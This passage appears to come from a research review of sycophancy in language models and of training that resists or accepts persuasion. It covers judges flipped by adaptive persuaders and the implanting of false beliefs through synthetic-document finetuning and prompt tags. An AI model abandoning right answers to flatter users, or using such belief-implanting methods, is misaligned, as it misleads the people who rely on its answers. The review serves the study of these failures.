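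The table shows an invented example with 1,000 questions. Each cell gives the number of answers that change, before and after training against sycophancy.

| | New text is sound | New text is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | Should keep it: 0 → 0 of 300 change | Should keep it: 150 → 30 of 300 change |
| First answer wrong | Should correct it: 160 → 40 of 200 change | No reason to change: 100 → 20 of 200 change |

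Suppose that whenever the model changes its answer, sound text leads it to the right answer and unsound text leads it to a wrong one. Training cuts the overall flip rate from 41% to 9%. In the top right cell, the only one a typical sycophancy test covers, the rate falls from 50% to 10%. But the model ends with 610 right answers both before and after training, because the 120 right answers it no longer abandons are offset by 120 corrections it no longer makes. If it had resisted pressure equally well without losing any corrections, it would have ended with 730.

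### Right and wrong suggestions lose the same influence

Consistency training teaches a model to answer as though the cue were absent, so it could easily cause this kind of loss. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested for it on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They compared the output, activation and attention versions with a fourth, rate matching, which samples many answers to each question and uses reinforcement learning to make the model pick the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

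All four versions used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, with the user's suggestion placed first. The suggestion was right for 239 of the questions. For the main comparison, the team took new questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. They suggested the right answer in one prompt and another wrong answer in a second prompt. The table shows how often the model adopted each suggestion, in percent.

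| Model and version | Right answer suggested | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, output | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 |
| Gemma, activation | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 |
| Gemma, attention | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 |
| Llama, output | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| Llama, activation | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Llama, attention | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Llama, rate matching | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

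The team attributes this to the training objective, which a model can fully satisfy by ignoring the cue. For Gemma, the output version's target was the model's answer without the cue, and that answer contradicted a correct suggestion in 144 of the 239 cases.

They also tried targets that depend on whether the cue is correct. One variant shifted the model's answer probabilities towards the suggested letter by Bayes' rule, as if the user were right with a fixed probability. The other used the answer key to correct the target when the user was right. On Gemma, both variants preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also of wrong ones.

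The Bayesian variant could hardly have done better. The user's words are the same whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested option by the same factor in both cases. A model can favour correct suggestions only if it already rates them more likely, and the original models did so by just 2 to 10 percentage points. The training data also provided little reason to follow the user, who was right 20% of the time, while a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Ignoring such a user is sensible, but doing the same with users who are usually right leads to mistakes.

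The training's effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. The activation version removed 93% of Llama's errors from wrong suggestions placed before the question, where they had appeared in training, but only 7% when they came at the end of the prompt. Rate matching still removed 62% there. When the team varied the position during training, the output version worked at the end of the prompt too, but it was no more selective.

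The mechanism that carries the cue seems to remain after training. The team took the errors that cues still caused after training and reset the activations of a few attention heads to their values from the prompt without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. On Gemma, training on the same answers with no cue in the prompt produced about two thirds of the output version's improvement on the trained cue, so much of that improvement did not come from learning about cues. On Llama, this control made the model follow cues more.

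### Corrective and corrupting changes

A user who gives an argument provides more to evaluate than one who only names an answer. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a team at Meta used nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, as judges that classify or grade text, for example as safe or unsafe. After the first verdict, the team pushed for the opposite one over ten turns, whether or not the first was right. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed, averaged over the nine judges, with the range across 14 judging tasks.

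| Kind of pressure | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 10–45 |
| Counterargument | 2–44 |
| Appeal to expert authority | 4–47 |
| Invented consensus of other reviewers | 19–71 |
| The four above in random order | 16–64 |
| Another model that adapts its arguments | 62–91 |

As a control, the team repeated the task, added random characters to the prompt, or swapped the order of two arguments. Only 2% to 9% of each model's verdicts changed, so random variation can't explain most of the effect.

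Five of the six datasets had labels giving the correct verdict. A change is corrective if it moves the verdict towards the label and corrupting if it moves the verdict away from it. Between 56% and 63% of the changes were corrupting with the first five kinds of pressure, and 70% were with the adaptive persuader. Significantly more than half of the changes were corrective in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, grading scale and pressure.

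These figures show that pressure generally made the judges less accurate, but not that the judges gave up right verdicts more readily than wrong ones. On a yes-or-no task, any change to a right verdict is corrupting and any change to a wrong verdict is corrective. If a judge was right 60% of the time and changed its verdicts at random, 60% of its changes would therefore be corrupting. Detecting such a difference would require comparing each judge's share of corrupting changes with its starting accuracy.

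The items were also unusually hard. On an unfiltered sample from one dataset, the first five kinds of pressure changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points, though the adaptive persuader did about as well as it had on the harder items. Verdicts changed most often on items where the nine judges initially disagreed. This is partly reasonable, since weaker evidence should be enough to change a verdict on a borderline case.

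### What training against pressure does to corrections

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two most important cells of the selectivity table. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the next message included a reference note supporting the right one.

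The models differed widely before any special training. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 71% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones after a note. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17% and corrected 54%. One model can therefore resist pressure much better than another and still accept almost as many corrections. All four models made fewer corrections when the user presented the note as a personal opinion.

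Ma and colleagues then used preference optimisation to train each model to keep correct answers under pressure, to accept good notes, or both. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Training succeeds if the first figure in each pair falls and the second rises.

| Questions | Trained only to resist: answers abandoned / corrections | Trained for both: answers abandoned / corrections |
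|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 / +0.1 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| Little-known subjects | −41.9 / +9.6 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| Fact verification | −32.9 / −53.7 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| Algebra word problems | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist pressure made it much worse at accepting corrections on fact verification but better at accepting them on little-known subjects, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Training for both goals worked on three of the four datasets for this model. Across all four models, Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in 7 of 16 cases after joint training, including some where the loss was only a few points.

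The trade-off may arise because pressure and evidence act through the same parts of the model. On the misconception questions, between 32 and 45 of the 50 most influential neurons were the same for pressure and evidence, as were 26 to 35 of the 50 most influential attention heads. The average shifts in activations also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6.

Even a perfectly selective model would show some overlap, because components that fetch and name an answer matter whenever the answer changes, as Chen and colleagues found for their retrieval heads. Ma and colleagues also measured both shifts against a prompt with no second message, so part of the similarity may arise only because the user replied at all. A neutral follow-up message would have been a better baseline.

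Shapira and colleagues found a similar link when they tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts and steering. Across open models and these interventions, the rate at which models adopted a user's answer correlated at 0.90 with how readily they updated on new information in general. When models were less sycophantic, they were often also less responsive to new information.

### Learning when to accept persuasion

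Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on debates in which changing one's mind was sometimes right. Two small models discussed trivia questions. At each turn they wrote several alternative replies, so the conversation branched into a tree. Each reply y received the score

s(y) = correct(y) + sum of the scores of the replies that directly follow it,

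where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply that only says "I disagree" can score well if it leads to right answers later. The team trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, with equal numbers of examples that called for resisting and for accepting.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent. In the misinformation test, an opponent argues for a false answer over several rounds. In the other test, the user replies, "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

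| Training | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 73.1 | 40.1 |
| Accept only | 85.8 | 65.2 | 55.7 |
| Resist only | 15.1 | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| Balanced | 22.7 | 73.2 | 73.4 |

The resist-only model's answers barely changed when it was challenged, but more than half of them were wrong. Its accuracy varied widely between training runs, so the average may not describe any of them well. The balanced model kept its accuracy and resisted most of the misinformation.

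Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested three models on debates where the model should change its answer in half of the cases. Balanced training raised their average accuracy from 48.9% to 63.9%. Always switching or never switching would score about 50%, so the untrained models showed almost no ability to tell when to switch. The trained models were still wrong in more than a third of cases.

The balanced models switched answers mainly when they gave the proposed answer a high probability and their own a low one. This works if the model has learned enough to give a correct answer a high probability once someone proposes it. It would work badly for the polished falsehoods in MisBelief, or for news that is surprising but true.

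### Weighing a source's reliability

When a model can't judge an answer directly, it can still consider how reliable the source is. Many training sets ignore reliability, labeling bare disagreement as something to resist and a reasoned message as something to accept. Yang and Yeung (2026) point out in *Resist, Update, Reject* that a model can then learn to respond to the form of a message, regardless of how reliable its source is. Ma and colleagues' joint training has the same weakness, since all their notes supported the right answer.

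Yang and Yeung showed the problem on Qwen2.5-7B with puzzles that have two possible answers. In training, they varied the weight on accepting testimony relative to resisting pressure. The table shows the percentage of correct responses. Its unreliable source is right exactly half the time, so its testimony gives no information about the answer.

| Weight on accepting testimony | Resists bare pressure | Follows a reliable source | Rejects an unreliable source |
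|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 0 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 54 | 30 |
| 2 | 31 | 97 | 0 |
| No training | 16 | 67 | 52 |

Raising the weight made the model trust both sources, and lowering it made the model distrust both. The model did not learn to tell them apart at any setting, and training removed some of the ability it had before.

They then built a training set in which the source states its reliability. Let p be the probability that the model should give its first answer, according to the clues in the puzzle. An independent source that is right with probability r now gives the opposite answer. In log-odds, the first answer stands at

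ln [ p / (1 − p) ] − ln [ r / (1 − r) ],

which is negative exactly when r > p. The model should therefore switch if the source is more reliable than the model is confident. For r = 0.75, the second term is 1.10. If p is 0.70, the total is 0.85 − 1.10 = −0.25, so the model should switch. If p is 0.80, the total is 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, and it should keep its answer.

After preference optimisation on balanced examples, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, compared with 64% before. The better supported its first answer was, the more reliable a source it needed before switching, as the rule requires, though it was slightly too reluctant to switch. A second form of preference optimisation reached 86%, while supervised training on the same correct responses reached only 50%. The output version of consistency training is also supervised, which may be one reason better targets did not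 make it selective, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The trained model usually kept its answer when a prestigious expert with a poor record disagreed. But it believed sources' claims about their own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted such a claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. A dishonest source could therefore sway the model by claiming to be right 95% of the time. Most real sources don't state how often they are right, and Yang and Yeung leave open whether the method works on ordinary text.

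### Beliefs trained in through documents

Another way to make a belief steadier is to train it into the model's weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true, and the model under study trains on them. The team implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. For comparison, they also put each claim in a persuasive system prompt.

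They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven.
- Robustness is whether the belief survives challenges, such as four turns of debate with another model or an instruction to reason from first principles.
- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

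Prompting and training both made the model use most of the claims in related tasks, but the model often gave up the prompted beliefs when challenged. It mostly kept the trained-in beliefs and often tried to convince its opponent, using details from the documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, extra reasoning made little difference to trained-in beliefs.

Slocum and colleagues infer that a prompt leaves the model's original belief in place, so it can return when someone questions the claim. Training can replace that belief and also supply supporting details. Varied training documents were important for the new belief to generalize. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that misleading text is less likely to change a model's belief in a fact when the model also knows related facts.

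An ordinary truth probe did not reveal the difference, because it classified most claims as true after either method, except the most absurd ones. A probe can therefore show that a model currently represents a claim as true, but not whether the belief would survive a challenge.

The trained-in beliefs failed when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the team trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, since the probes may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style.

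In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined the two approaches. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. Then they put new claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on a claim without mentioning where it came from. The rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

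These beliefs were still weaker under pushback than those trained in one at a time. Sutradhar and Roger decoded the model's middle layers into words and found few related to falsehood, whereas the original model produced many for the same claims. They fitted the decoder on the original model, so it may have missed a signal that training moved. The experiment suggests that training can narrow the gap between prompted and trained-in belief, but it does so by teaching a model to accept whatever appears in one part of its context.

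All the claims in Slocum and colleagues' depth tests were false, so the opponents in the debates were right. When the trained models kept asserting these claims, they were rejecting sound corrections, the failure in the bottom left cell of the selectivity table. The method doesn't check whether a document is true, so a developer who used it to protect accurate beliefs would also protect any plausible errors in the documents.
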